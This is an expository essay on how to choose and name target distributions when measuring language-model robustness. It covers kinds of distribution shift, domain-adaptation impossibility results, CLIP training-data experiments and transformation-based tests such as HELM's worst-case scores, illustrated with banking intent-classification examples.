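# Choosing the target distribution when measuring the robustness of language models

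## Reference data, target data and three kinds of shift

Before banks and hospitals use a language model to handle messages from the public, they want some idea of how often it will make mistakes. A model is robust if it keeps working on inputs unlike those its developers trained or tested it on. To measure robustness, a researcher runs the model on a set of changed inputs and counts the errors. The result depends on which inputs the researcher chooses, because a model can cope with misspelled messages and still fail on the transcript of a phone call. The researcher is choosing a target distribution, meaning the inputs on which they want to know how the model performs and how often each kind occurs.

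### The ordinary test

Most tests start from a single data set. The developers split it at random, train the model on one part and score it on the other. Because the split is random, the training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. A distribution here is the set of probabilities with which different inputs and their correct answers occur in some setting. A score on an i.i.d. test therefore measures how well the model does on new examples from the distribution it was trained on.

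Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe how researchers for decades usually tested language systems on random splits. They report that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Meanwhile, other researchers kept finding that models with the best scores on random splits failed when the genre, topic or group of speakers changed.

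*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) provides an example of the ordinary test. It introduced BANKING77, a collection of 13,083 customer-service questions about banking, each labelled with one of 77 intents, or things the customer wants. Some intents are similar. For example, one covers top-ups (payments into the account) that failed, and another covers top-ups that seemed to succeed and were then reversed. After further training on questions from this collection, BERT, an early language model, labelled 93.66 percent of the test questions correctly. With only ten training examples per intent, it labelled 83.42 percent correctly.

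To say what such a figure estimates, write x for the input, y for its correct answer and f for the model, so that f(x) is the model's answer. A loss L(f(x), y) puts a number on each mistake; when the task is to sort messages, it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let P stand for the reference distribution, the one behind the original test set. The model's expected error on P is its average loss over examples from P:

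R_P(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from P.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has every message a bank might receive. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls it the true risk and distinguishes it from the empirical risk, the average loss over the n examples at hand. If those examples are i.i.d., the empirical risk approaches the true risk as n grows. For an error rate like BERT's 6.34 percent, a test set of 3,000 questions would give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

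Robustness needs another distribution besides P. Call it Q, the target distribution. The quantity of interest is then

R_Q(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from Q.

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness similarly, as a model's accuracy on a distribution other than the one it learned from. With a loss of 0 or 1, that accuracy is 1 − R_Q(f). Testing the model on another ten thousand questions from P would make the estimate of R_P(f) more precise, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about R_Q(f) unless we can assume something about how P and Q are related.

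Wang and colleagues compare Q with the training data, whereas P, as defined above, is the distribution of the test set. After a random split, the training and test data have the same distribution. They may differ for a large model trained on much of the web. Hupkes and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot inspect such a model's training data, so many studies merely assume a shift between training and test data. Outsiders can at least inspect the original test set, so it is the more usable point of reference.

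### One question to a bank

Suppose a customer writes, "I tried to top up my account and it didn't go through." There are three common ways to turn a test made of such messages into a robustness test.

A program can add typing errors to a customer's message, producing "I treid to top up my acount and it didn't go throguh." The customer still wants the same thing, so the original label still holds. A rule or program that alters an existing input is a transformation, and it is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. When the program adds typing errors, we want the model's answer to stay the same (invariance). If it changed an amount of money in the question, we might want the answer to change with it (equivariance).

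Or the researcher can take a question from another source, such as a medical help line: "I took my tablets twice this morning, what should I do?" This changes the domain. A domain is roughly a body of text from one kind of source, though researchers dispute the word's exact meaning. None of the bank's 77 intents fits the question. Tamang and colleagues describe a distinction between a domain (the inputs and their probabilities) and a task (the possible answers and the rule that leads from input to answer). Swapping in the medical question while keeping the bank's labels changes the task as well as the domain. To measure a change of domain alone, the researcher needs a task that makes sense for both sources, such as deciding whether a message needs a reply within the hour.

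The customer might also have phoned, and a transcript might read "yeah hi, um, so I was trying to put money on my account and it, it didn't go through". On social media, the same complaint could be "topup failed AGAIN lol". These versions differ in style, meaning how something is said rather than what is said, although the two are hard to separate in collected text. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Intent Detection from Spoken Data* (2021) introduced MInDS-14, which provides spoken banking requests as test data, with 14 intents from a commercial e-banking system and recordings in 14 language varieties. But BANKING77 has 77 intents, so a gap between a model's scores on the two datasets would combine the effect of speech with the effect of the different label set.

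A bank may encounter all of this at once in practice. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes an AI assistant for banking customers in Malaysia, whose financial queries are often vague, grammatically inconsistent and written in a mix of languages. The assistant's developers trained its intent recogniser on about 100,000 anonymised examples with these patterns.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

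Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. To see what kinds there are, split the joint probability of an input and its answer into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x).

The joint distribution P(x, y) equals P(x) · P(y|x), where P(x) is how often input x occurs and P(y|x) is how likely y is to be the right answer for that input. It also equals P(y) · P(x|y), where P(y) is how common answer y is and P(x|y) is how often input x occurs among inputs whose right answer is y. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays fixed.

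In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of answers for a given input does not, so Q(x) differs from P(x) while Q(y|x) = P(y|x). (A covariate is an input variable.) If the bank gains many customers who write in clipped lower-case phrases, "topup failed" becomes a more frequent message, but its meaning stays the same.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, so that Q(y) differs from P(y) while Q(x|y) = P(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from X-rays. In its training data 0.1 percent of patients have the disease, but in January the model suddenly predicts it for 5 percent. An outbreak has made the disease more common without changing what it looks like on an X-ray.

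At the bank, an outage of the top-up system would do the same. Suppose 5 percent of customers with a failed top-up and 5 percent of those with a delayed transfer write only "where is my money", and nobody else does. In an ordinary week, failed top-ups make up 2 percent of all messages and delayed transfers 6 percent. Three out of four people who write "where is my money" are therefore waiting for a transfer, and that is the model's best guess. During the outage, failed top-ups rise to 18 percent of messages and delayed transfers stay at 6 percent. Three out of four are now asking about a top-up, so the old guess is usually wrong.

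So P(y|x) has changed in this example too, at least for the ambiguous message. This is still label shift because customers with a given problem write as they did before. Lipton and colleagues use that constancy to estimate the new category frequencies. They run the unchanged model on new cases without labels and count how often it gives each answer. From the reference data they know how often the model mistakes one category for another, so they can solve a set of linear equations for the new frequencies. The method requires that every category in Q also occurred in P, and that the model's pattern of mistakes differs enough between categories for the equations to have a single solution. They note that the problem has no solution without some assumption about what P and Q share.

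Concept shift is a change in the right answer to the same input, so Q(y|x) differs from P(y|x). BANKING77 labels the question "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" as linking an existing card. If the bank began to cancel every card reported lost, the right label would become ordering a new one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions a model trained before 2023 that may still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain, although the correct answer to the same question has changed to Inter Miami.

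Papers use these terms differently. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(y|x) with the inputs held fixed. Lipton's group would not call this label shift, and Hupkes and colleagues note that others call it concept shift. Tamang and colleagues use the term "semantic shift", which includes the appearance of categories the model has never seen. The definitions above follow the 2026 survey, whose account of label shift agrees with Lipton's.

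When the same words call for a different answer, the reason is often that something outside the text has changed, such as whether there is an outage today. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that such variables, which a model cannot read off its input, can distort both training and evaluation. Sometimes one can add the missing fact to the input. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Once the input also names the product, the two readings no longer conflict, and any remaining shift is a covariate shift.

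A real target rarely involves only one kind of shift. Moving from the bank to the help line changes the inputs, the frequencies of the answers and perhaps the standard for a correct answer. When P(x) and P(y|x) both change, Hupkes and colleagues call this full shift. Much research on language models proceeds as if only the inputs changed. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) group three lines of work under covariate shift and warn that test data can violate the assumptions of covariate shift.

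### Where the target examples come from

None of these definitions depends on how the examples were obtained, though common labels often mix this with the kind of shift. "Domain" and "style" describe what differs between P and Q, while "transformation" describes how someone made the examples of Q. A study that contrasts "transformations" with "style shifts" therefore sorts tests by two criteria at once, and some tests will belong in both groups.

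Hupkes and colleagues keep the criteria apart. Their taxonomy, which they applied to 449 papers, classifies an experiment by its motivation, by the kind of generalisation it tests, by the type of shift, by the source of the shift, and by the stage of a model's development at which the shift occurs. Under source they list four possibilities:

- naturally occurring shifts, where two existing bodies of text simply differ;
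- splits of natural text along a line the experimenter picks, such as sentence length;
- generated shifts, where one side is natural and somebody has constructed the other;
- fully generated data, where training and test examples are both artificial.

The three kinds of shift are ordered roughly by how much the experimenter controls. An experimenter who uses two existing collections controls neither the texts nor how they are divided. One who splits a single collection controls the division, and one who generates all the data controls both the texts and the division.

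When choosing a target, it is easier to consider only where the examples of Q came from. They may have been found, selected from existing data, altered or generated from scratch. These four origins do not correspond exactly to the categories in the taxonomy. For example, if a system was trained on real bank questions, a test set of questions invented by a language model is generated from scratch, while a set of real questions with added typing errors is altered, but the taxonomy classes both as generated shifts. The table combines the origin of the examples with the three changes from the bank example.

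| Examples of Q | Typing errors | Another domain | Another style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Messages that customers mistyped themselves | Questions to a medical help line | Transcripts of calls to the bank |
| Selected | Misspelled messages from the bank's archive | Health questions from a mixed collection | The most casual messages in the archive |
| Altered | Test messages in which a program has swapped letters | Bank questions that a model has turned into medical ones, with new correct answers | Test messages that a model has rewritten as hurried notes |
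| Generated | Mistyped messages that a model invented | Medical questions that a model invented | Calls from a language model that plays the customer |

A shift is natural if it occurs in text that people produced for their own purposes, and synthetic if a program or model made it. The top row of the table is natural and the bottom two are synthetic. Shifts made by selecting from existing data are harder to classify. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) produced a label shift in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by drawing about 34 percent zeros and 2 percent each of sevens, eights and nines. People wrote every digit, but the researchers chose the proportions. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) also divided an existing collection, WildChat, which holds a million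 real queries to OpenAI's models. They grouped its English prompts by time, type of user and place. A deployed system would encounter these differences anyway, and Hupkes and colleagues count differences between time periods as natural.

The "altered" row shows most plainly that a transformation can imitate a style. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) used a language model to help rewrite each of 716 short requests in three ways. In these requests, operators state what performance they need from a computer service. One version is a list with typically three to five typing errors and shortcuts such as "pls", to imitate someone in a hurry. Automatic tests checked that numbers and units were preserved. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025) used transformations for two columns of the table. A set of rules misspelled financial questions, and a language model shortened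 others to resemble what people type into a search engine. One of the shortened questions no longer names the filings it asks about, so even a plausible imitation of style can drop content.

Privacy is one reason researchers alter a dataset even when real target data exist. Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026), in *The Hidden States Cookbook*, wanted to know how greetings, politeness and off-topic remarks affect intent recognition. Their industrial partner could not share its customers' conversations, so they artificially added such remarks to BANKING77. The standard classifier reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 88.80 on the clean questions and 87.67 on the altered ones. They trained a separate classifier for each version, so training and test data matched in both tests, and the gap does not measure how much the added remarks would affect a classifier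 trained on clean questions.

Measuring the change from R_P(f) to R_Q(f) requires using the same f for both. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) meets that condition by testing the same 41 models on 500 requests from the MASSIVE data set, with and without random typing errors. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on the clean requests, at 71.8 percent, but it lost nearly nine times as many percentage points to typing errors as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3. The typing errors came from a single random draw, so the exact ratio could well differ with another draw.

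## Why a robustness score needs a named target distribution

"Model A is robust" sounds like a complete statement, but it leaves out the inputs on which A is supposed to keep working. The argument for always naming them has three premises:

- Robustness is performance on some distribution Q other than the reference distribution P.
- A model can do well on one Q and badly on another, and the better of two models on one Q can be the worse on another.
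- No model does well on every Q.

If these three premises are true, nobody can check a claim of robustness, or rank two models by it, until someone names Q. The first premise is the definition of robustness given earlier, but the other two need support.

### Two models and two kinds of shift

Here is an invented example. A bank is choosing between two models for sorting customers' messages, and it has run both on three tests.

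| Percent correct (invented) | Original test | Typing errors | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 88 | 70 |
| Model B | 86 | 78 | 80 |

Model A hardly suffers from typing errors but loses 20 points on transcribed calls. Which model copes better with shifted inputs depends on how many of those inputs are speech. Let s be that share, with typing errors making up the rest. The two models then score

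A: 88(1 − s) + 70s = 88 − 18s

B: 78(1 − s) + 80s = 78 + 2s

A and B both score 79 at s = 0.5. A scores higher when s is below that, and B scores higher when it is above. A real bank also receives ordinary messages like those in the original test. If these make up 50 percent of the total, typing errors 20 percent and calls 30 percent, A scores 83.6 and B scores 82.6. If ordinary messages fall to 40 percent and calls rise to 40 percent, B leads by 82.0 to 81.6.

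The ranking also depends on whether one compares scores or drops in score. At s = 0.4, A scores 80.8 on the shifted inputs and B scores 78.8. But A has dropped 9.2 points from 90.0, while B has dropped 7.2 from 86.0, so a report that gave only the drops would favour B. The bank should still prefer A for these inputs, because A sends more of the messages to the right desk.

How often rankings reverse in practice depends on how closely scores on different shifts are correlated. A pair of image models described below is one example of a reversal.

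### No model does well on every distribution

For any model f, there is a target distribution Q on which f gets every message wrong, so R_Q(f) = 1. Q has the same messages as the bank's original test, at the same frequencies, but a different answer key. The new key marks some other answer correct wherever f was right and is otherwise unchanged.

Nobody would want to test on this Q, since it would count a complaint about a failed top-up as, say, a request for a new card. But to rule it out, we have to say which distributions count, and that is already a step towards naming the target. An obvious restriction is to allow only covariate shift, which leaves the right answers fixed. A flawless model would then do well on every Q, but any other model would still score zero on a Q made up entirely of inputs it gets wrong. The image dataset ImageNet-A is close to such a Q. *Data Determines Distributional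 Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a set of natural images that its makers kept because a standard classifier, ResNet-50, had misclassified them.

A developer could try to do better on the new distribution through domain adaptation, which means learning from labelled examples of one distribution to predict on another, but this cannot always succeed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose some region of inputs occurs under Q but never under P, and consider two versions of Q that have the same inputs but opposite right answers in that region. The training data are identical, so the learner produces the same model for both versions, and each answer it gives in the region is wrong under one of them. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the region's share of Q. If the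 region holds 40 percent of the target messages, the model gets at least 20 percent of the target messages wrong under at least one version.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, go further. Their learner receives labelled examples from P and also unlabelled examples from Q. (The paper uses the two letters the other way round.) It succeeds if, with high probability, its error on Q comes within a small margin of the lowest error in a fixed class H of classifiers. They consider three assumptions that might make this possible:

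- covariate shift;
- similar inputs, meaning that no two classifiers in H disagree much more often under one distribution than under the other;
- a shared solution, meaning that some single classifier in H has a low error on both.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" proves that every learning algorithm without labelled examples from the target distribution Q can fail on Q, even when covariate shift holds and the source and target inputs are similar. It can also fail when covariate shift holds and a single model would do well on both distributions.

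One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the training inputs, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are the target inputs, all labeled 1. Each classifier in H has a cut-off and outputs 1 to the left of it and 0 to the right. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions, so no point has two labels. The inputs are also similarly distributed, since any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the training points as of the target points. Yet a classifier that fits the training data outputs 0 almost everywhere and is wrong on almost every target point.

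The example is artificial, but the same weakness matters for text. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples, so any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. A chat message and a call transcript hardly ever match word for word, so a researcher who assumes covariate shift between chats and calls could almost never find out from the data that the assumption is wrong.

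There is a guarantee if the inputs are similar and a shared solution exists. Zhao restates it from Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For yes-or-no questions and any classifier f in H,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

Here d(P, Q) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between the pair's rates of disagreement under P and Q. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any one classifier in H achieves. In the example with the line, d is tiny but λ is close to 1, so the bound is uninformative. Calculating d requires inputs from Q, and calculating λ also requires their correct answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) compares the bounds that researchers have proved since, most of which also contain a term that cannot be estimated.

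Stronger assumptions can help, but a learner may still need many examples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume that the two distributions are closely related and that a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. The number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, but most of them can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

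These theorems deal mostly with yes-or-no classification, and they concern guarantees that must hold for every pair of distributions meeting the assumptions. A single contrived pair is enough to rule out such a guarantee, so the theorems do not predict that the bank's model will fail on phone calls. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that domain adaptation works in practice. The theorems go further than the reversed answer key because they show that the problem remains after such perverse targets are excluded, and that a cleverer algorithm does not remove it. The bank can avoid the problem if it only wants to test its model. With 500 labelled transcripts of calls, it could estimate an accuracy of 70 percent with a standard error of about two points, without assuming anything about how calls relate to written messages. But it has to choose Q first, by deciding to collect transcripts of calls.

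### Worst cases, averages and consistency

Reporting each model's worst score does not avoid the choice, because someone must still choose the set of distributions from which the worst score is taken. In the invented example, the worst scores are 70 for A and 78 for B, so B ranks higher. If the bank had not tested speech, they would have been 88 and 78, and A would have ranked higher. According to Zhao, a set that is too large includes distributions with arbitrary answers, on which no model can succeed, while one that is too narrow may omit the shift that matters once the model is in use. A bank may have good reason to judge a model by the customers it serves worst, but it must first decide which groups of customers to distinguish.

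Averaging over many shifts has a similar problem, because an average needs weights. Equal weights for typing errors and speech imply that the bank receives as many calls as misspelled messages. The weights can also change by accident. Suppose the bank adds a second test of typing errors, with slightly different misspellings, and both models score as they did on the first. The plain average over the three shifted tests is now 82 for A and 78.7 for B, where before it was 79 for each. A now scores higher only because typing errors count twice, although neither the models nor the bank's customers have changed.

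Consistency looks more promising because measuring it requires no answer key for the shifted inputs. The tester gives the model a message and an altered copy and counts how often the two answers differ. If the alteration preserves the correct label, the model can gain or lose accuracy only where its answer changes. So if it changes its answer on a share c of the messages, its accuracy on the altered copies is within c of its accuracy on the originals. For example, a model that scores 90 percent on the originals and changes 5 percent of its answers must score between 85 and 95 percent on the copies.

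That is useful when labels are expensive. But the 90 percent came from a labelled test, and without that test we can infer very little from consistency. A program that answers "lost card" to every message never changes its answer and is nearly always wrong. Consistency is also measured only on the alterations the tester chose. A low c for typing errors doesn't limit how much accuracy could drop on speech, and most phone calls have no typed original to compare them with.

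### Models trained on most of the web

Large language models raise another difficulty because their training data cover much of the public web, including misspelled posts, interview transcripts, medical forums and arguments on social media. If the training data include every kind of text, then no input is unfamiliar to the model, and a robustness test seems to have nothing to measure.

The objection is right about one thing. If "shift" means a difference from the training data, outsiders often cannot tell whether there is one. Zhao represents the training data as a mixture,

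P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M,

where each P_j is one source of text and α_j is its share. Usually the mixture is opaque, so it is hard to state which targets it covers. A model can then look robust merely because a test resembles its training data.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *At the Edge of Understanding*, where they needed inputs that were certain to be unfamiliar to the model. They solved it by training a small model, with 25 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typing errors, so any misspelled word would be new to the model. They then counted the model's active features, which are patterns in its activations that a second, smaller network has learned to pick out. Nearly 30 percent more features were active when every word contained a typing error than when the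 text was clean. The researchers could say what distribution the misspelled text had shifted from only because they controlled the model's training data.

For other models, a tester can still name a target, such as "English-language calls to this bank in 2026, transcribed by its current software, with the intents its staff recorded". This description specifies a distribution whatever the model was trained on. With the original test set as the reference, the tester can measure and compare R_P(f) and R_Q(f). But the tester still won't know whether the model did well on Q because its training data included many similar calls or because it can handle kinds of language absent from that data.

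A model may handle an input badly even though its training data contained similar ones. Suresh and colleagues also added typing errors to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but not to the instructions. With errors in only 5 percent of the words, accuracy averaged over five random placements of the errors fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1 to 74.9 for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3 to 86.5 for GPT-5-thinking-nano. They call these inputs out-of-distribution, which is doubtful, because models trained on web text have surely seen many misspelled words. But the loss of accuracy is real under either description. These models are small and no longer recent, so the size of the loss may differ in the best current systems.

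Web data also omits most private calls to banks and any text about products or laws that did not exist when the developers collected it.

### What happened when researchers removed the stylised images

Whether the training data covered a target matters most when someone wants to use results on one distribution to predict performance on an untested one. A model that does well on sketches because it has learned to recognise objects in any style should also do well on woodcuts, but we should expect less of a model that does well because it trained on millions of sketches. The best experiment on this question concerns CLIP, a kind of model trained on captioned images to match text with pictures.

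CLIP had seemed unusually robust. Fang and colleagues report that most models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the same test, while CLIP lost 6. They examined five possible causes, including the amount of training data and the use of captions. To isolate the effect of captions, they found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained models on them with either captions or class labels. The captions made no difference to robustness. The main cause of CLIP's robustness was the more diverse distribution of its training images.

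That still left two explanations open. Diverse photographs might have taught CLIP something general, or the training data might have included the styles used in the tests. An earlier study had removed near-copies of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but other images in the same styles remained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 6.4 percent of that reduced training set still consisted of renditions, such as drawings, paintings and clip art, and set out to remove them all.

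They began with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. They sorted 19,000 of these, and 12,000 images from the usual test sets, by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. They judged mainly by texture, since renditions simplify or flatten the fine surface detail that photographs keep. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, setting the thresholds so that 98 percent of the validation images accepted into a class belonged there. This gave them about 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, because in several of them at least 5 percent of the images were the wrong kind.

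They then trained CLIP models from scratch on four training sets of equal size. One set held only photographs. In two others, they replaced 13 or 16 million photographs with renditions. The fourth was a random sample of the web collection, which they estimated to be 8 to 14 percent renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images (57 million each) | Photographs, % correct | Renditions, % correct |
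|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random web sample | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Training without renditions gave less than half the accuracy on renditions that the other models reached, but slightly higher accuracy on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the random sample at sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as its counterpart on most rendition tests.

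The filter removed ambiguous images along with the renditions, which might have caused part of the drop relative to the random sample. But the models with 13 and 16 million replacements were trained only on images that the filter had accepted as photographs or renditions, and they did slightly better on renditions than the random-sample model. This suggests that the loss of ambiguous images did not cause the drop. On a separate set of test images, about 5 percent of those the filter accepted as photographs were something else, so a few renditions probably stayed in the training set. Without them, the figure could be somewhat below 17.81.

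Still, 17.81 percent is far above chance with hundreds of possible classes, so the model did learn something about drawings from photographs. A model with more photographs in its training set also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Familiarity is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how much related material a model has seen as well as how much of the style itself.

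The first and last rows of the table show two real models changing places. The photographs-only model leads by 2.7 points on photographs but trails by almost 22 on renditions. On the original, uncleaned tests, the random-sample model led on both, by 0.7 points on photographs. So the ranking on photographs depended on whether the tests contained only photographs, even though both versions had the same name. The rendition score also has built-in weights, because it is a plain average over seven test sets, three of which consist of sketches or quick drawings.

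For someone who wants to classify sketches, the random-sample model's 39.58 percent accuracy is a fair estimate of how it will do on sketches and similar images, regardless of how it learned to classify them. The score is poor evidence of how the model would do on a style missing from its training data. The photographs-only model shows how much lower accuracy on such a style might be.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to text, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested only images. They expect the same pattern in other domains but foresee difficulty where a shift is hard to characterise, as shifts in text style often are. They could use texture to separate photographs from drawings, yet a quarter of the web images were ambiguous even at the classifiers' ordinary thresholds. No comparable feature obviously separates speech from writing, and the web contains many edited interviews,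 subtitles, scripts and chat logs that belong partly to both. A filter strict enough to remove everything speech-like might also remove most informal writing, which would make it hard to attribute a drop in the score to the removal of speech.

Computation is a further obstacle. Each CLIP model took several days to train on four or eight graphics processors. A large language model needs vastly more computation, and the experiment requires training at least two from scratch. Using TinyStories would take less computation, but Suresh and colleagues, who used it to control what a very small model had read, looked mainly at the model's internal features, not its accuracy on a task. A language model's score on transcribed speech probably depends a good deal on the transcripts in its training data. The factor of 0.4 applies to CLIP on drawings, and there is no reason to expect the same number for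 text.

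## Transformations of existing test inputs

The easiest way for a bank to test how its model handles misspelled messages is to reuse messages it has already labelled, which saves the work of collecting and labelling new ones. The tester alters the text of a labelled message in one or more ways, decides on the correct answer to each altered version, and scores the model on every version. Few testers reread thousands of altered messages, so most rely on a rule about how each alteration affects the correct answer.

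Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "I sent 40 pounds to Anna and 25 pounds to Ben. How much did I send in total?" The correct answer is 65 pounds. If a program misspells "pounds" as "poinds", the correct answer is still 65, so we want invariance. If the program changes 40 to 50, the correct answer rises to 75, so we want equivariance. For an alteration t, the two conditions are

invariance: f(t(x)) = f(x)

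equivariance: f(t(x)) = g(f(x)),

where g is the known effect on the answer, here adding 10. Since a model can meet both conditions with wrong answers, testers usually score each version against its own correct answer, which they carry over if the alteration is label-preserving and recompute if it isn't.

### Average and worst-case scores

Let s_ij be 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. With n questions and m versions of each, there are two common ways to combine the scores:

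average score = (1/nm) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij

worst-case score = (1/n) Σ_i min_j s_ij.

The worst-case score takes the lowest score among each question's versions and averages those over the questions. Here is an invented example.

| | Original | Typing errors | Lower case | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
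| All questions | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The average score is 78 percent and the worst-case score is 33 percent. The model gets two of the three questions right under either alteration alone, but only one right in all three versions.

A worst-case score is useful for measuring how many questions a model can answer however the customer types them. It underestimates how many customers will get a correct answer, because each customer sends only one version. It also tends to fall as the tester adds versions. If a model had a 90 percent chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, its worst-case score would be about 73 percent with three versions and 35 percent with ten. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same alterations.

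### HELM, contrast sets and GEM

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, including question answering, search and sentiment analysis. In 14 of these, they measured the worst-case score over small edits that should not change the meaning, such as different capitalisation and common misspellings. They left out the two summarisation scenarios because it is hard to specify how the reference text should change when the output is long.

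They chose mild edits mainly for practical reasons. The same program can misspell the questions of almost any test, and the tester doesn't need to know how the model was trained. To measure robustness to a change of domain or social group, they would have needed test data labeled by domain or group, as well as information about the models' training data. They also decided against searching for the most damaging edit to each question because that takes many queries.

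The models they tested are now of historical interest. The sharpest drop they highlight is for TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters. Its score on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, fell from 72.6 percent to 38.9 percent with the edits. The second figure is a worst-case score, so the model may have done better on a typical edited question.

Equivariance was harder to test on this scale, because no general program can change the meaning of any question and supply the new answer. Liang and colleagues used contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues had introduced in 2020. In a contrast set, a dataset's creators edit its examples by hand and record the new answers. For instance, they might change "a film worth seeing" to "a film not worth seeing", which turns a positive review into a negative one. Such sets existed for only two of the 16 scenarios, one with yes-or-no questions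 and one with film reviews.

Contrast sets can expose a model that ignores most of its input. A model that calls every review positive gets one review wrong in every pair with opposite correct answers, so its worst-case score over such pairs is zero.

Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, built 80 challenge sets, or special test sets, for GEM, a benchmark for systems that generate text. They kept three sources of test items apart:

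- 31 sets are subgroups of the original test, such as inputs of a certain length.
- 24 sets contain altered inputs, for example with typing errors, without the final punctuation mark, or with their parts in a different order.
- 25 sets contain data from outside the original test.

Mille and colleagues call the last group "data shift", but 22 of its sets are samples from the training and validation data, used mainly to check whether a model does better on examples it has already seen. For the other three, they collected news articles about Covid-19 because the original training articles predate the pandemic. Adding typing errors to those older articles could not have tested a model on this new topic.

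Each altered set has about 500 items, and Mille and colleagues compare the model's score on it with its score on the unaltered versions of the same items. If they had used the score on the full test instead, part of the difference might have come from those items being easier or harder than the rest.

### What distribution an altered test represents

An altered test set represents a target distribution Q. One draws an example from Q by drawing a question and its answer from P, picking an alteration at the rate set in the program, and applying it. The topics, authors and questions remain those of the original test. If every alteration preserves the label, each answer is also as common as before, so Q(y) = P(y).

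Real misspelled messages may differ from the original test in more than spelling. A customer whose card has just been stolen may type in a hurry, so misspelled messages could include a higher share of theft reports than other messages do. Swapping letters in the bank's existing test would not raise that share. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their fairness tests, which replaced words of standard American English with African American English ones. The altered text still reflects what speakers of standard American English wrote about, so the researchers also compared accuracy on real text from different groups wherever a dataset recorded the group.

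A worst-case score does not correspond to any one distribution of this kind, because the version of each question that counts depends on the model. In the invented example, the misspelled version of question 2 and the lower-case version of question 3 reduce the score. Another model might fail on other versions, and its worst-case score would then be based on a different mix of inputs.

### When an alteration changes the correct answer

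A typing error can produce another real word, as when "I have not received my card" becomes "I have now received my card". The first customer is waiting for a card, while the second may want to activate one. Lower-casing can hide a name. "How do I pay Bill?" is about sending money to a person, but "how do i pay bill?" looks like a question about bills.

A paraphrase can drop a condition. If "Can I withdraw cash abroad without a fee?" becomes "Can I withdraw cash abroad?", the correct answer may change from no to yes. This does no harm in some tasks, such as sorting messages by topic, because both questions are about withdrawals.

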